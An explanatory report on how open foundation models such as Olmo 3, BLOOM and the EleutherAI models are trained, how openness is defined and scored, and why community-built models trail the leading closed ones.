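# Open-source foundation models made outside Big Tech, and why they trail the leading closed models

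## How a foundation model is made, and what each stage needs

A foundation model is a large neural network trained on a broad collection of data and then adapted to many tasks, such as answering questions, translating or writing software. Most widely used ones are language models, which take in text and produce text. The best known belong to companies like OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which keep their models closed, meaning customers can use them only through the company's own service. Since 2021, volunteers, universities, nonprofits and public bodies have also built foundation models and published them for anyone to use, but none of these has matched the best closed model of its day. BLOOM, built by an international group of researchers, was an early example. Olmo, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, and Apertus, from a group of Swiss public institutions, are more recent.

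Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, divide the making of a foundation model into six stages, from collecting data to updating a system already in use, and note that the stages need different inputs. One stage requires chips and another requires skilled people's time, so a group can be well equipped for some stages and badly equipped for others.

The leading companies publish little about their methods, so this section uses Olmo 3 as its worked example. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of making the model, including the text it was trained on. The model is much smaller than the leading ones, but it went through the same kinds of training.

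### Parameters and tokens

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple calculating units. Each connection between two units has a strength, which is a number called a parameter that training can change. The values of the parameters at the end of training are the model's weights, though people often use the two words interchangeably. Olmo 3 comes in two sizes, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Anyone who has the weights and a fairly short program that describes how the layers fit together has the model.

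Before the network processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are common words or pieces of rarer ones. The web text that Ettinger and colleagues prepared came to 36.5 trillion bytes and about 8.1 trillion tokens, so a token averages four or five characters of English.

### Collecting and filtering text

The raw material is mostly web pages. The Olmo team started from 104 web snapshots from Common Crawl, a nonprofit whose archive anyone can download. The snapshots contained 252.6 billion documents. Simple filters removed spam and adult sites, documents that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or internal repetition, and everything not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Much of the remainder was duplicated text, because a crawler revisits the same sites. Deleting exact copies reduced the count to 12.8 billion, and deleting near-copies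 reduced it to 9.8 billion, less than 4% of the original number. A last pass removed passages that recur across pages, such as headers and footers.

The developers then have to decide how much of each kind of text to use. Ettinger and colleagues sorted web pages into 24 topics and 20 quality grades, and added scientific PDFs, computer code, mathematics pages and encyclopedias, for a pool of about 9 trillion tokens. To find a good mixture, they trained many tiny models of 30 million parameters, each on a different blend, and used the test results to fit a formula that predicts how a blend will do on each task. They then searched for the blend with the best prediction. The final mix has 5.93 trillion tokens, of which 76% are web pages, 14% scientific PDFs and 7% code. The mix leaves out about two thirds of the web pages in the pool. The very best pages appear about seven times, according to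 Wolfe's *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance*.

Good text is the scarce input at this stage, although Common Crawl provides text in bulk for free. The team repeated some of the good text because there wasn't enough of it. Separating good text from the rest also takes a lot of labour.

### Pretraining

In pretraining, the model goes through this text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually follows more probable. For the larger Olmo 3 model, it made one adjustment per batch of about 8 million tokens, or well over 600,000 in total. The network picks up grammar and geography, imperfectly, because they help to predict text. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any passage but makes a poor assistant because it may well respond to a question with more questions.

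How much calculation this takes follows from a short count. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so two operations. Working back through the network to find out how each weight should change costs about twice as much, so four more. OpenAI researchers set out this count in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), and it gives the rule of thumb that the field still uses:

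training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. For a model of 32 billion parameters and 5.9 trillion tokens, the size of the larger Olmo 3:

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (5.9 × 10^12) ≈ 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP

The rule is approximate because it leaves out the computation that grows with the length of the input, which is usually a small part of the total. Many of the largest models now use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and for those the rule should count only the parameters in use. The Olmo 3 team also did not follow its plan exactly. It stopped the main run at 5.5 trillion tokens, then added about 0.3 trillion in two short follow-up phases. One of these, midtraining, concentrated on higher-quality material such as math and code problems. The other used long documents so that the model could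 handle inputs of up to about 65,000 tokens. Training still took about 1.1 × 10^24 operations in total.

Ettinger and colleagues measured a training speed of 1,960 tokens per second on one Nvidia H100, a processor widely used for this work. At that speed, a single H100 would have needed about 95 years to process all the training tokens. The team used 512 of them for the first nine and a half days and 1,024 for another 35, crashes and restarts included, and finished pretraining in about 47 days.

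Chips are by far the scarcest input at this stage. Building the base model took over 90% of the Olmo 3 project's compute. The chips also have to work as one machine. Wolfe explains that each server of eight H100s held its own copy of Olmo 3, and at every adjustment all 128 servers had to average their corrections over a fast network before continuing. The Olmo team's cluster of 1,024 chips was far smaller than usual for pretraining, which Bengio and colleagues say takes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips running for weeks or months.

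### Post-training

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Olmo 3 Think, the version that writes out its reasoning before it answers, went through three kinds of post-training in sequence.

Post-training began with supervised fine-tuning, which uses the same procedure as pretraining but on requests followed by good responses. Wolfe counts about 2.3 million examples. People can write such responses, but the Olmo team used two existing open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, to generate missing ones, and discarded answers that failed a check.

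Preference training came next. The model trains on pairs of answers to the same request, one better than the other, and the algorithm makes the better one more probable relative to the worse. Traditionally, human raters choose the better answer. The Olmo team instead had a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family write the better answers and a tiny model from the same family write the worse ones. Wolfe reports that further training on the larger model's answers alone made Olmo 3 worse, while training on the pairs made it better, so the contrast between the two answers seems to matter more than the quality of either.

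The last step was reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. The model attempts each problem several times, a program marks the attempts, and the algorithm makes the successful ones more probable. In mathematics, the program compares the final answer with the known one. For code, it runs a set of tests. The software discards problems on which every attempt gets the same mark, because the model learns nothing from them. This method saves a lot of work because it doesn't require worked solutions, but people still have to supply problems of the right difficulty with answers a program can check. Ordinary conversation can't be checked this way, so the team used another language model to judge it.

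All this took about nine days, a fifth as long as pretraining. Skilled people are harder to find than computing power. Ettinger and colleagues acknowledge that the theory of post-training is less developed than that of pretraining, especially for reinforcement learning, so they ran each step several times with different settings and kept what worked. Knowing which settings to try and which examples to collect comes mostly from experience. Bengio and colleagues likewise class post-training as moderately compute-intensive and very labour-intensive.

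Chips still make some difference. After the first release, the Olmo team continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 chips, which produced a stronger model, Olmo 3.1 Think. Bengio and colleagues also find that recent progress has come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer. The leading companies may therefore use a smaller share of their compute on the base model than the Olmo team, which used nine tenths for Olmo 3.

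### Testing

Developers test a model throughout its development to learn which changes help. They mainly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. MATH, for example, consists of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions. The larger Olmo 3 base model scored 43.8% on MATH, and the finished model, Olmo 3.1 Think, scored 96.2%. Post-training accounts for much of the difference, but probably not all of it, because the team used separate test suites for base and finished models.

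Ettinger and colleagues wanted to test ideas on small, cheap models, but small models do no better than chance on many mathematics and coding tasks, so a better recipe and a worse one can get the same score. The team instead measured the probability the small model assigned to the correct answer, which starts to change much earlier. They also dropped some yes-or-no benchmarks, on which models tended to switch between answering yes to everything and answering no to everything. The final suite used to guide the base model had 43 tasks, and the team held back four other benchmarks until release so that nobody could tune the model to them.

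That precaution matters for every comparison between open and closed models. If the training text contains benchmark questions, a problem researchers call contamination, the score partly measures memory. Bengio and colleagues add that many benchmarks are out of date or cover a narrow set of tasks, and that systems often do worse in real use than their scores suggest. Testing therefore also needs skilled people, to write questions that no model has seen and that resemble real work. It needs some chips as well, since models that reason at length take a long time to answer test questions.

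### Serving a model, and holding its weights

A finished model still has to run somewhere. Companies usually build a larger system around it, with a chat window, web search and filters for harmful content. ChatGPT is such a system, and GPT-5 was one of the models inside it. Every answer uses compute, and long reasoning uses more. This stage also needs users, which money cannot quickly buy. Users bring in revenue, and their requests and complaints show the developers where the model fails, which feeds into the next round of training. A group that publishes its weights and lets others run the model gets much less of this revenue and feedback.

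A company can offer a model as a service or publish its weights, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI has done both with Kimi K3.1 Pro. When Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, tried the model on 23 October, Moonshot offered it only through an API, which lets a customer's software send text to the company's computers and get text back. The price was $2 per million tokens sent and $10 per million received. With API-only access, the company can alter the model, refuse a customer or shut the service down, and the customer cannot inspect the model. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. Anyone can now download all 2.8 trillion parameters from Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page, run the model on their own machines without sending Moonshot any text, and train it further. Bengio and colleagues stress that a developer cannot recall weights after release, and that users can remove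 the safeguards more easily once they have the weights.

Someone who has a model's weights may still lack the hardware to run it. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up 2.8 terabytes, the memory of 35 H100s. The larger Olmo 3 model, at two bytes per parameter, takes up 64 gigabytes and fits on one H100. The weights alone are also not enough to repeat the training, which requires the data and the code.

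*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first among closed models as of 3 December 2026. It ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models, a few months behind Fable 5.2, and Amazon's Ergo first among American open-weight models. All three come from well-funded companies.

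## What counts as open, and who counts as outside Big Tech

People call Kimi K3.1 Pro, Ergo and Olmo 3 "open models", but their makers released very different things. Moonshot published Kimi's weights, while the Allen Institute for AI published Olmo's weights, training text, code and a long account of its methods. The makers also differ. Moonshot is a Chinese start-up, the Allen Institute is a nonprofit, and Amazon, which made Ergo, is one of the world's largest companies. A claim about open models is therefore unclear unless it specifies which parts of the model are public, and who made and paid for it.

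Whether a model is open is largely independent of whether its developer belongs to Big Tech. Google's T5, an early language model, meets the best-known definition of open-source AI, while models from Mistral, a French start-up, do not.

### Closed, open-weight and fully open

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one that comes with its complete weights and tokenizer, a full account of its architecture, and enough code to run it on any input. A fully open model also comes with its training data and training code.

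The difference affects what outsiders can learn about a model. A closed model can change substantially under the same name. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of whether a number is prime, on which the results of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by up to 60% between March and June 2023. OpenAI has since withdrawn both of those GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can repeat the test on them. Downloaded weights stay the same, and they let a researcher see the probability the model assigns to every possible next token. Explaining why a model behaves as it does may still require the training data or code. For example, outsiders can check Olmo 3 for contamination by searching its training text for benchmark questions, but they cannot do this when a company keeps the text private.

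### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a nonprofit, has maintained a widely accepted definition of open-source software since 1998. The definition requires the source code, in the form a programmer would use to change the program. A neural network has no exact counterpart to source code, because nobody writes its weights by hand, so the OSI published a separate Open Source AI Definition in October 2024.

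Under that definition, anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. The Open Source Initiative holds that people can exercise these freedoms only if they have the weights, the complete code for preparing the data and for training and running the model, and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". The description must cover where all the data came from and how the developers selected, labelled and filtered it, and must list every dataset that others can download or buy, with directions for getting it.

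The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* does not always require developers to release their training data. It sorts the data into four legal classes. Developers must share open data, which anyone may copy and redistribute. They must say where to find public data that is not free to redistribute and data that others can obtain from a third party. If they cannot share data at all, as with medical records, they need only describe it in enough detail for another hospital to build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients.

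Deciding how much description is enough takes judgement. While drafting the definition, the OSI cited Falcon, a model from a state research institute in Abu Dhabi, as one that would fail under any licence because its makers did not share data information. By the final version, the OSI listed Falcon among the models that would probably pass if their licences changed. Its volunteers passed Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5, and failed Meta's Llama 2, Mistral's Mixtral, Microsoft's Phi-2 and X's Grok. The OSI says that these results helped it test the definition and are not certifications.

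### The dispute over training data

Some open-source developers think the definition is too lenient. They argue that without all the training data, nobody can fully reproduce a model or check it for bias and security problems.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) gives a mainly legal reason for not requiring developers to share their training datasets. Its *Explaining the concept of Data information* discusses the Pile, the text collection used to train Pythia, which went offline after an allegation of copyright infringement. Sharing the Pile appears to be legal in Japan and may or may not be legal in the European Union. If the definition required the dataset, Pythia might count as open source only in Japan, or might have stopped being open source when the Pile went offline. In federated learning, which trains a model on data that never leaves its owners' machines, there is no dataset to share.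 All Things Open adds that EU copyright exceptions let developers train on protected text but not redistribute it, so a duty to publish would limit open projects to smaller collections than their closed rivals use. The OSI also suspects that closed companies trained on the same disputed material, but this is harder to prove when the data is secret, so developers who disclose their data take on more legal risk than those who don't.

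Free software groups usually take the stricter line, but they are less certain about training data. The Free Software Foundation, quoted in a presentation by the OSPO Alliance (2025), would call a system that learns from private medical data nonfree but thinks using it could be "ethically excusable". Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy does not yet know whether respecting users' rights requires public training sets, and expects a good answer to take at least a decade.

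Other critics find the definition too strict. The OSPO Alliance records their argument that training code and data-processing code can't be necessary for modifying a model, because people have made thousands of modified versions of Llama without Meta's. This is true of adapting a finished model, but someone who wants to remove a source from the pretraining text or try a different mix of data has to train the model again from the start. Much of the dispute is about which of these activities counts as "modifying" a model.

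The definition has had limited influence so far. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward* (2024) welcomed its clear stance on what is not open source, but called its data requirements contentious. OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026) counted only 25 organisations and 170 individuals that had endorsed it, few of them developers. In 2025, a group called the Open Weights Alliance responded with an Open Weights Definition, which guarantees only the freedoms to use and to share. The G7's digital ministers said in 2026 that the meaning of open-weight and open-source AI "remains disputed".

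Most of the prominent releases would fail the OSI's test. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, reports in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined in August came with the data recipe the OSI asks for. Some other open models do include it. The OSI's volunteers had passed an earlier Olmo, and the Mozilla report's introduction praises the Swiss group behind Apertus for releasing weights, data and training code.

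### Scoring openness by degrees

Two indices give scores instead of a pass or a fail. The *Openness Index Methodology* from Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that benchmarks AI models, awards up to three points for each of six things: access to the weights, the licence on the weights, access to the training data, the licence on the data, disclosure of the training method, and release of the training code. It scores pretraining and post-training data separately and averages the two scores. It then scales the total from a maximum of 18 to a maximum of 100.

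Olmo 3 gets full points everywhere except for its data licence, which earns one point of three because it requires users to credit the source. Its total is 16 of 18 points, for a score of 89, the highest on the index, tied with Apertus. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B v2 gets 12 points, for a score of 67, partly because Nvidia released over a trillion tokens of pretraining text but not all of it. A closed model with an API that hides some of its output, such as GPT-5 nano, gets one point, for a score of 6.

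The European Open Source AI Index, run from Radboud University in the Netherlands, uses a longer list of criteria, including data and weights for both the base model and the finished one, training code, documentation of the code and hardware, a peer-reviewed paper, and licences. The editors mark each model as open, partially open or closed on each criterion. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025), who run the index, compare openness to press freedom, which also comes in degrees and has several parts. Of the 123 models in their ranking of late August 2026, the top four were YuLan-Mini from a Chinese university, Apertus, BLOOMZ (a version of BLOOM) and Olmo 3. DeepSeek V3.2 was 74th, Kimi K2.5 was 82nd and Mistral Large 3 was 96th.

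Scores help compare models, but a high score can hide a serious restriction. BLOOM, for example, ranks near the top of the European index but fails the OSI's definition because of its licence. In an OSI forum thread titled *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, one participant objects that treating openness as a matter of degree helps "open washers", meaning companies that use the label for restricted releases. This worry seems somewhat overdone, since both indices rank models from companies that withhold their data well below Olmo.

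### What the licences allow

A licence sets out what people may do with the weights they have downloaded. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) divides licences into permissive and custom ones. The common permissive licences, MIT and Apache 2.0, long predate today's language models. They let anyone use, modify, sell and redistribute the material, provided they keep the licence notice. DeepSeek uses MIT, and OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma 4 use Apache 2.0. The Linux Foundation's OpenMDW gives similar permissions but is written to cover weights, data and code together.

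None of these licences requires a company to publish its data. According to the Open Source Initiative (OSI) in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, half of the ten most-used models in a 2026 Mozilla ranking had OSI-approved licences, but such a licence does not mean that a model meets the OSI's definition of open-source AI.

Custom licences add conditions, often aimed at large competitors. Meta's Llama 2 licence required any company with over 700 million monthly users to negotiate separately, and prohibited using the model's output to improve other language models. Moonshot's terms have become stricter. As Willison (2026) shows in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, the licence for Kimi K2 only required very large products to display the model's name. The Kimi K3 licence requires a separate agreement from any company that sells access to models and has a total revenue above $20 million over twelve months.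 This clause would hardly affect a university or a small business, but it lets Moonshot set terms for the cloud companies that could otherwise resell its model for free.

Other conditions govern how people use the model. Llama has an acceptable-use policy, and the terms of the first three generations of Gemma allowed Google to restrict use remotely. Lambert points out that courts have not tested many of these terms, so it is unclear how enforceable they are.

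Many developers attach no licence to their models. In a talk published as the Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025*, Gabriel Toscano of Duke University described an analysis of about 20,000 models found by searching for "open" or "open source" on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Nearly 60% had no licence, which leaves users unsure what they may do with them, and around 23% used Apache 2.0.

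### Who made the model, and who paid

"Big Tech" has no official definition. It usually means Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and increasingly Nvidia. On that reading, OpenAI and Anthropic are outside Big Tech, as are Moonshot, DeepSeek and every volunteer project. The group is too mixed to explain anything about capability, so it helps to look at the kinds of maker:

- Volunteers work without pay and often meet online. EleutherAI, which led the work on Pythia, began this way.
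- Universities contribute researchers and students. A team mostly from the University of California, Berkeley made Vicuna.
- Nonprofits such as the Allen Institute employ full-time staff but have no shareholders.
- States and public bodies fund models such as Apertus, and often own the supercomputers.
- Start-ups spend investors' money and expect to earn it back.
- Large technology firms can pay for a model out of the profits of other businesses.

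The first four kinds produce what can be called community-built models. The term describes who made a model, regardless of who lent the computers, and does not imply that anyone could join in. Most teams, including the Olmo team, develop a model among themselves and then release it, but a few projects, such as BLOOM, let outsiders take part from early on.

Start-ups outside US Big Tech can still have Big Tech backing and budgets that no volunteer group has. Outlook Business' *China’s Moonshot seeks revenue sharing deals with US tech giants* reports that Moonshot, a Chinese start-up, raised more than $2 billion in May 2026 and that its backers include Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies.

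### Hard cases

BLOOM is a community-built model, made by hundreds of researchers on a French public supercomputer. Lambert counts it as fully open because its developers released the weights, data and code. Its licence prohibits certain uses, which the OSI's definition doesn't allow, though the OSI thinks BLOOM would probably pass with a different licence. BLOOM is about as open as Olmo for studying how a model works, but a business has to read the licence terms before using it.

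Academic researchers made Vicuna by training Meta's LLaMA weights further on conversations, but Meta had paid for the pretraining. The original LLaMA was licensed for research only, and its terms also apply to models derived from it. Vicuna shows what a small group can add to a company's model, but it is little evidence of what such a group could build from scratch.

DeepSeek and Kimi are open-weight models from companies outside US Big Tech. Artificial Analysis gives DeepSeek V3.2 no points for disclosing data, although DeepSeek describes part of its method. As Willison notes, Moonshot consistently calls Kimi K3 "open weight" rather than "open source", and that label is accurate.

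Nvidia's Nemotron models are close to fully open, but Nvidia is not outside Big Tech in any useful sense. It dominates the market for AI chips and is one of the largest companies in the world. It also publishes more than almost any other company. It licenses the Nemotron models under OpenMDW and has released much, but not all, of their training data. Artificial Analysis gives Nemotron 3.5 Super VL a score of 83, just below Olmo.

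Amazon (2026) calls Ergo "a fully open-weights model". "Fully" describes the weights and does not mean the data is open. Ergo is released under Amazon's own licence. Businesses may customise the model, run it on their own hardware and build it into commercial products, according to Webindia123's *Amazon launches open-weights AI model Ergo for commercial use* (2026), but The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) warns of trade-offs in the licence.

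Mistral released its Large 3 model in December 2025 under Apache 2.0 and gave no information about the training data. Liesenfeld (2025) accused the company of open-washing and argued that such releases draw attention away from projects like Apertus. Mistral wrote its own licence for Large 4, released in October 2026. *Mistral Large 4* (Cornelißen, 2026) sums up the licence as free unless you sell hosting of the model. Mistral's announcement calls the model "open-weight", which is a fair description.

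Olmo is the clearest case of an open model made outside Big Tech, since a nonprofit made it and published nearly everything. But the OSI wrote in 2024 that Dolma, the text collection behind the early Olmo models, seemed to have the same legal uncertainties as the Pile, though nobody had sued. And some of Olmo 3's post-training examples came from DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose training data is secret.

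| Maker | Mainly the weights | Weights, code and much or all of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers, universities, nonprofits, public bodies | Vicuna (on Meta's base model) | Olmo, Apertus, BLOOM (with limits on use) |
| Start-ups | DeepSeek, Kimi, Mistral | none of these cases |
| Large technology firms | Ergo | Nemotron (part of the data withheld) |

Mozilla reports that open models have "caught up on capability and price", and a note on the same page defines "open" as having downloadable weights. Most of its comparisons are between Kimi K3 and closed models, so the claim applies to the category that contains Kimi. Even there it is approximate, since Mozilla puts the best open model three points behind the closed leader. The claim is false for the category that contains Olmo, Apertus and BLOOM. Kimi K3 shows that a company with billions of dollars can come close to the frontier and release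 the weights, but its results offer little evidence about whether a nonprofit or a group of universities could do the same.

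## The first community-built models, 2021 to 2023

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in 2020 and offered it only through an API. It had 175 billion parameters, and no public model came close to it. Most of the early community-built models began as attempts to rebuild something a company had not released, first GPT-3 and later the training data of Meta's LLaMA.

### EleutherAI: volunteers on lent machines

EleutherAI started in July 2020 as a server on the chat platform Discord. Its founders, Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao, wanted to replicate GPT-3 and publish the result. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, recall that most early members were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. Nobody drew a salary, and there was no formal membership. Anyone could read almost all of the discussion and join in. A member with an idea usually ran the first experiments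 alone, recruited helpers in the chat, and then asked for a share of the group's computing power.

Companies supplied that computing power. Leahy already had access to a Google programme that lends researchers its AI chips, called TPUs. In January 2021 the group announced that CoreWeave, a cloud company, would provide enough chips to train a model of GPT-3's size. EleutherAI (2021) explains in a history of its first year that no money changed hands. In return, the volunteers would thank CoreWeave loudly, publish the weights, and try to make a smaller version that was cheaper to run. CoreWeave, a small competitor of Microsoft's cloud business, had an obvious interest in a free alternative to GPT-3. Google's motive was less clear. In *The scaling will continue until performance saturates* (2021), the newsletter Import AI called it "quite mysterious" that Google was helping people copy GPT-3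 without really acknowledging that it was doing so.

OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training text, so the volunteers made their own collection, the Pile, and published it on New Year's Day 2021. *The Pile* (2021) describes 825 GiB of English text from 22 sources. The volunteers were appalled by the typical Common Crawl pages they looked at, so only 18% of the mix comes from there. The rest includes biomedical papers, court opinions, patents, computer code, film subtitles, books and emails from the energy company Enron.

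The group's first language models, GPT-Neo, had 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. The volunteers regarded them as practice, left them on a hard drive for months before releasing them in March 2021, and were surprised by how many people wanted them. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, followed in June after about five weeks of training on Google's TPUs. InfoQ (2021) reported that it was about as accurate as the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. Within a year, the volunteers had matched a GPT-3 of similar size, but the full GPT-3 was almost thirty times larger.

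### GPT-NeoX-20B and the limits of volunteering

A worldwide chip shortage delayed the larger model. CoreWeave's cluster was ready in the second half of 2021, and the group trained on 96 Nvidia A100s, the generation before the H100. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) reports a measured speed of 117 trillion operations per second on each chip. At that speed, a training run as large as GPT-3's would have taken almost eleven months, and the group settled for 20 billion parameters.

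According to EleutherAI's account of the following year and a half, the volunteers needed two weeks to get the cluster's network working properly. They had also set aside too little storage for the intermediate copies of the model, so somebody had to move files by hand, and the run crashed more than once because everyone forgot. With no computing power to spare for finding good settings, Black and colleagues chose the learning rate, which controls how far each adjustment moves the weights, by interpolating between the values OpenAI had published for two sizes of GPT-3. They concede that their settings were almost certainly not the best. They also found a coding mistake in the model's layers too late to restart, although small tests suggested that it did no harm.

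GPT-NeoX-20B finished training in late January 2022 after more than 400 billion tokens. Assuming the usual six operations per parameter per token, training took about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly a sixth of the compute used for GPT-3. The nearest open competitor was a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta's FairSeq family. GPT-NeoX-20B did better on 22 of 32 evaluations and worse on four, and the other six were too close to separate the two models. It was good at arithmetic for its size, probably because the Pile contains many equations.

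The group's budget also limited its testing. Researchers often put a few solved examples before a test question, and they call the test "five-shot" when there are five. The group tested its own model both with and without examples, but OpenAI charged for every GPT-3 query, so the group could afford to test GPT-3 only without them. It skipped coding benchmarks because of their difficulty and cost.

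When EleutherAI released the weights in February 2022, GPT-NeoX-20B was the largest English language model that anyone could download. The group then almost fell apart. Leahy left to found Conjecture, an AI safety company. Gao and Ben Wang, who had led the work on GPT-J, joined OpenAI, and the start-up Stability AI hired most of the people who knew how to build image generators. Phang and colleagues report that volunteers tended to lose interest and to deliver work late or not at all. According to EleutherAI, Stella Biderman, who took on reviving the group, concluded that it was too chaotic and could hardly keep people when it trained them in skills worth several hundred thousand dollars a year and expected them to work unpaid. She helped contributors find funding for part-time work, Stability AI provided support, and in early 2023 EleutherAI became a nonprofit research institute.

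The group also decided to study language models instead of competing to build the largest. Other organisations had begun to publish large models, and by the group's own count, GPT-NeoX-20B was tied for sixth place among public models by the end of 2022.

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, once on the Pile and once on a copy without near-duplicates. All sixteen models were trained on about 300 billion tokens, with the same text in the same order within each set. The team saved each model at 154 points, so researchers can study it at different stages of training and know exactly what text it had been trained on by then. In one experiment, the team repeated the last part of training with most masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones, and the models' gender bias fell on a benchmark. In another, the larger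 models did better on questions whose key terms were common in the training text, but this link appeared only after about 45% of training.

Nobody could have run these experiments on GPT-3. Biderman and colleagues cared more about keeping the models comparable than about high scores, and Pythia scored about as well as other open models of the same size. Its low rank on a leaderboard is therefore weak evidence of what the group could have built with the same resources.

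### BLOOM: a thousand researchers and a public supercomputer

BigScience, the collaboration that built BLOOM, began with a grant of computing time from GENCI, a French public body, on Jean Zay, a government-funded supercomputer near Paris. The start-up Hugging Face and French researchers in natural language processing set up the project and then opened it to others. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) report in *BLOOM* that more than 1,200 people from 38 countries registered, of whom hundreds contributed directly to something the project released. The participants, who included linguists, lawyers, philosophers and anthropologists, divided the work among 30 groups. BigScience was less open than EleutherAI in that outsiders could not read its internal discussions.

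The participants wanted a model for many languages. They began with eight of the most widely spoken and later added related ones. Any three people fluent in another language could add it if they agreed to choose the sources and guide the processing. The final collection, ROOTS, holds 1.61 terabytes of text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages, from 498 datasets. Fluent speakers set the filters for each language, and the project asked some owners of the text, including the newspaper *Le Monde*, for permission to use it. Sources chosen by hand did not yield enough text for a model of this size, so 38% of ROOTS comes from an existing collection of crawled web pages.

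English makes up 30% of the text by size, simplified Chinese 16%, French 13%, and Spanish and computer code 11% each. Chitumbuka, a language of Malawi and Zambia, has the least text, about 170 kilobytes, which is less than a short novel.

Training BLOOM took about three and a half months on 384 A100 chips. One or two chips failed in a typical week, but spare servers took over, and the software saved the model every three hours. An earlier trial run of a 104-billion-parameter model on older V100 chips had broken down irrecoverably. The team blamed the V100s' 16-bit number format, float16, which covers a narrow range, so values that grow too large overflow. A100s also support bfloat16, which takes up the same space but covers the range of 32-bit numbers at lower precision. The team switched to bfloat16 for BLOOM, which solved the problem.

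The team was still cautious and kept an extra layer that made training more stable, although its own experiments had shown that the layer made models worse at tasks when they were given no examples. This was a reasonable trade for a project with only one chance at a three-month run. The trials also used a lot of computing. Le Scao and colleagues estimate that the final run caused only about 37% of the carbon emissions from the project's computing on Jean Zay, with earlier training runs, evaluation and other work causing the rest.

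### Why more compute than GPT-3 did not make BLOOM better

BLOOM was released in July 2022 with 176 billion parameters, almost exactly as many as GPT-3, and was trained on 366 billion tokens. Epoch AI, a research institute, lists 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP of training compute for BLOOM and 3.1 × 10^23 for GPT-3. Based on training compute, BLOOM should have been slightly ahead of GPT-3.

BLOOM scored about the same as the original GPT-3 on Stanford's HELM, a suite of English tests with five solved examples per question. It scored below OPT, a 175-billion-parameter copy of GPT-3 that Meta had released to researchers two months before BLOOM came out, and below OpenAI's newer InstructGPT.

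Le Scao and colleagues also compared BLOOM with OPT on seven language-understanding tasks from the SuperGLUE benchmark. BLOOM was generally behind when the prompt contained no examples. With one example, it was ahead on four tasks and level on the other three. This is weaker evidence than the HELM results, because both models' average scores were close to chance on most of these tasks.

BLOOM did better in other languages. It summarised texts in several languages better than OPT, and it translated from Hindi into English better than M2M-100, a much smaller model that Meta had built for translation. But it could hardly translate between Swahili and Yoruba. It solved 15.5% of programming problems at the first attempt, while GPT-NeoX-20B, with a ninth of the parameters, solved 15.4%.

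There are three common explanations for BLOOM's results, and each fits a different comparison.

**BLOOM's training text was split among many languages.** If 30% of the text was English, BLOOM was trained on about 110 billion tokens of English, while GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens that were nearly all English. This could explain why BLOOM's additional compute brought no advantage on English tests, and why OPT did better on HELM. But the effect seems modest, since BLOOM roughly kept up with GPT-3 despite training on so much less English. Biderman and colleagues looked for a penalty for multilingual training and found it "minimal and inconsistent". BLOOM did worse than comparable models on three benchmarks but not on five others. Some of what a model learns from French or Chinese text probably also helps it in English.

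**The model was too large for the amount of text.** In March 2022, researchers at DeepMind published *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, usually called the Chinchilla paper after the model it introduced. They found that developers had been making models too big and training them on too little text. The best ratio for a given amount of compute was about 20 tokens per parameter, and BLOOM had about 2. Putting that ratio into the rule of thumb shows what BLOOM's budget could have bought, with N for the number of parameters:

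6 × N × 20N ≈ 3.9 × 10^23, so N ≈ 57 billion

With the compute used for BLOOM, BigScience could have trained a 57-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens, which would probably have scored higher. But BigScience had already started training when "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" appeared, and could only add 25 billion tokens of repeated text at the end. EleutherAI reached the paper's recommended ratio of tokens to parameters by luck. GPT-NeoX-20B was still improving after one pass through the Pile, so the volunteers began a second pass.

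BLOOM was trained on few tokens per parameter, which helps explain why it soon looked weak next to models that companies designed after March 2022. This cannot explain why BLOOM failed to beat GPT-3, because GPT-3 was trained on even fewer tokens per parameter.

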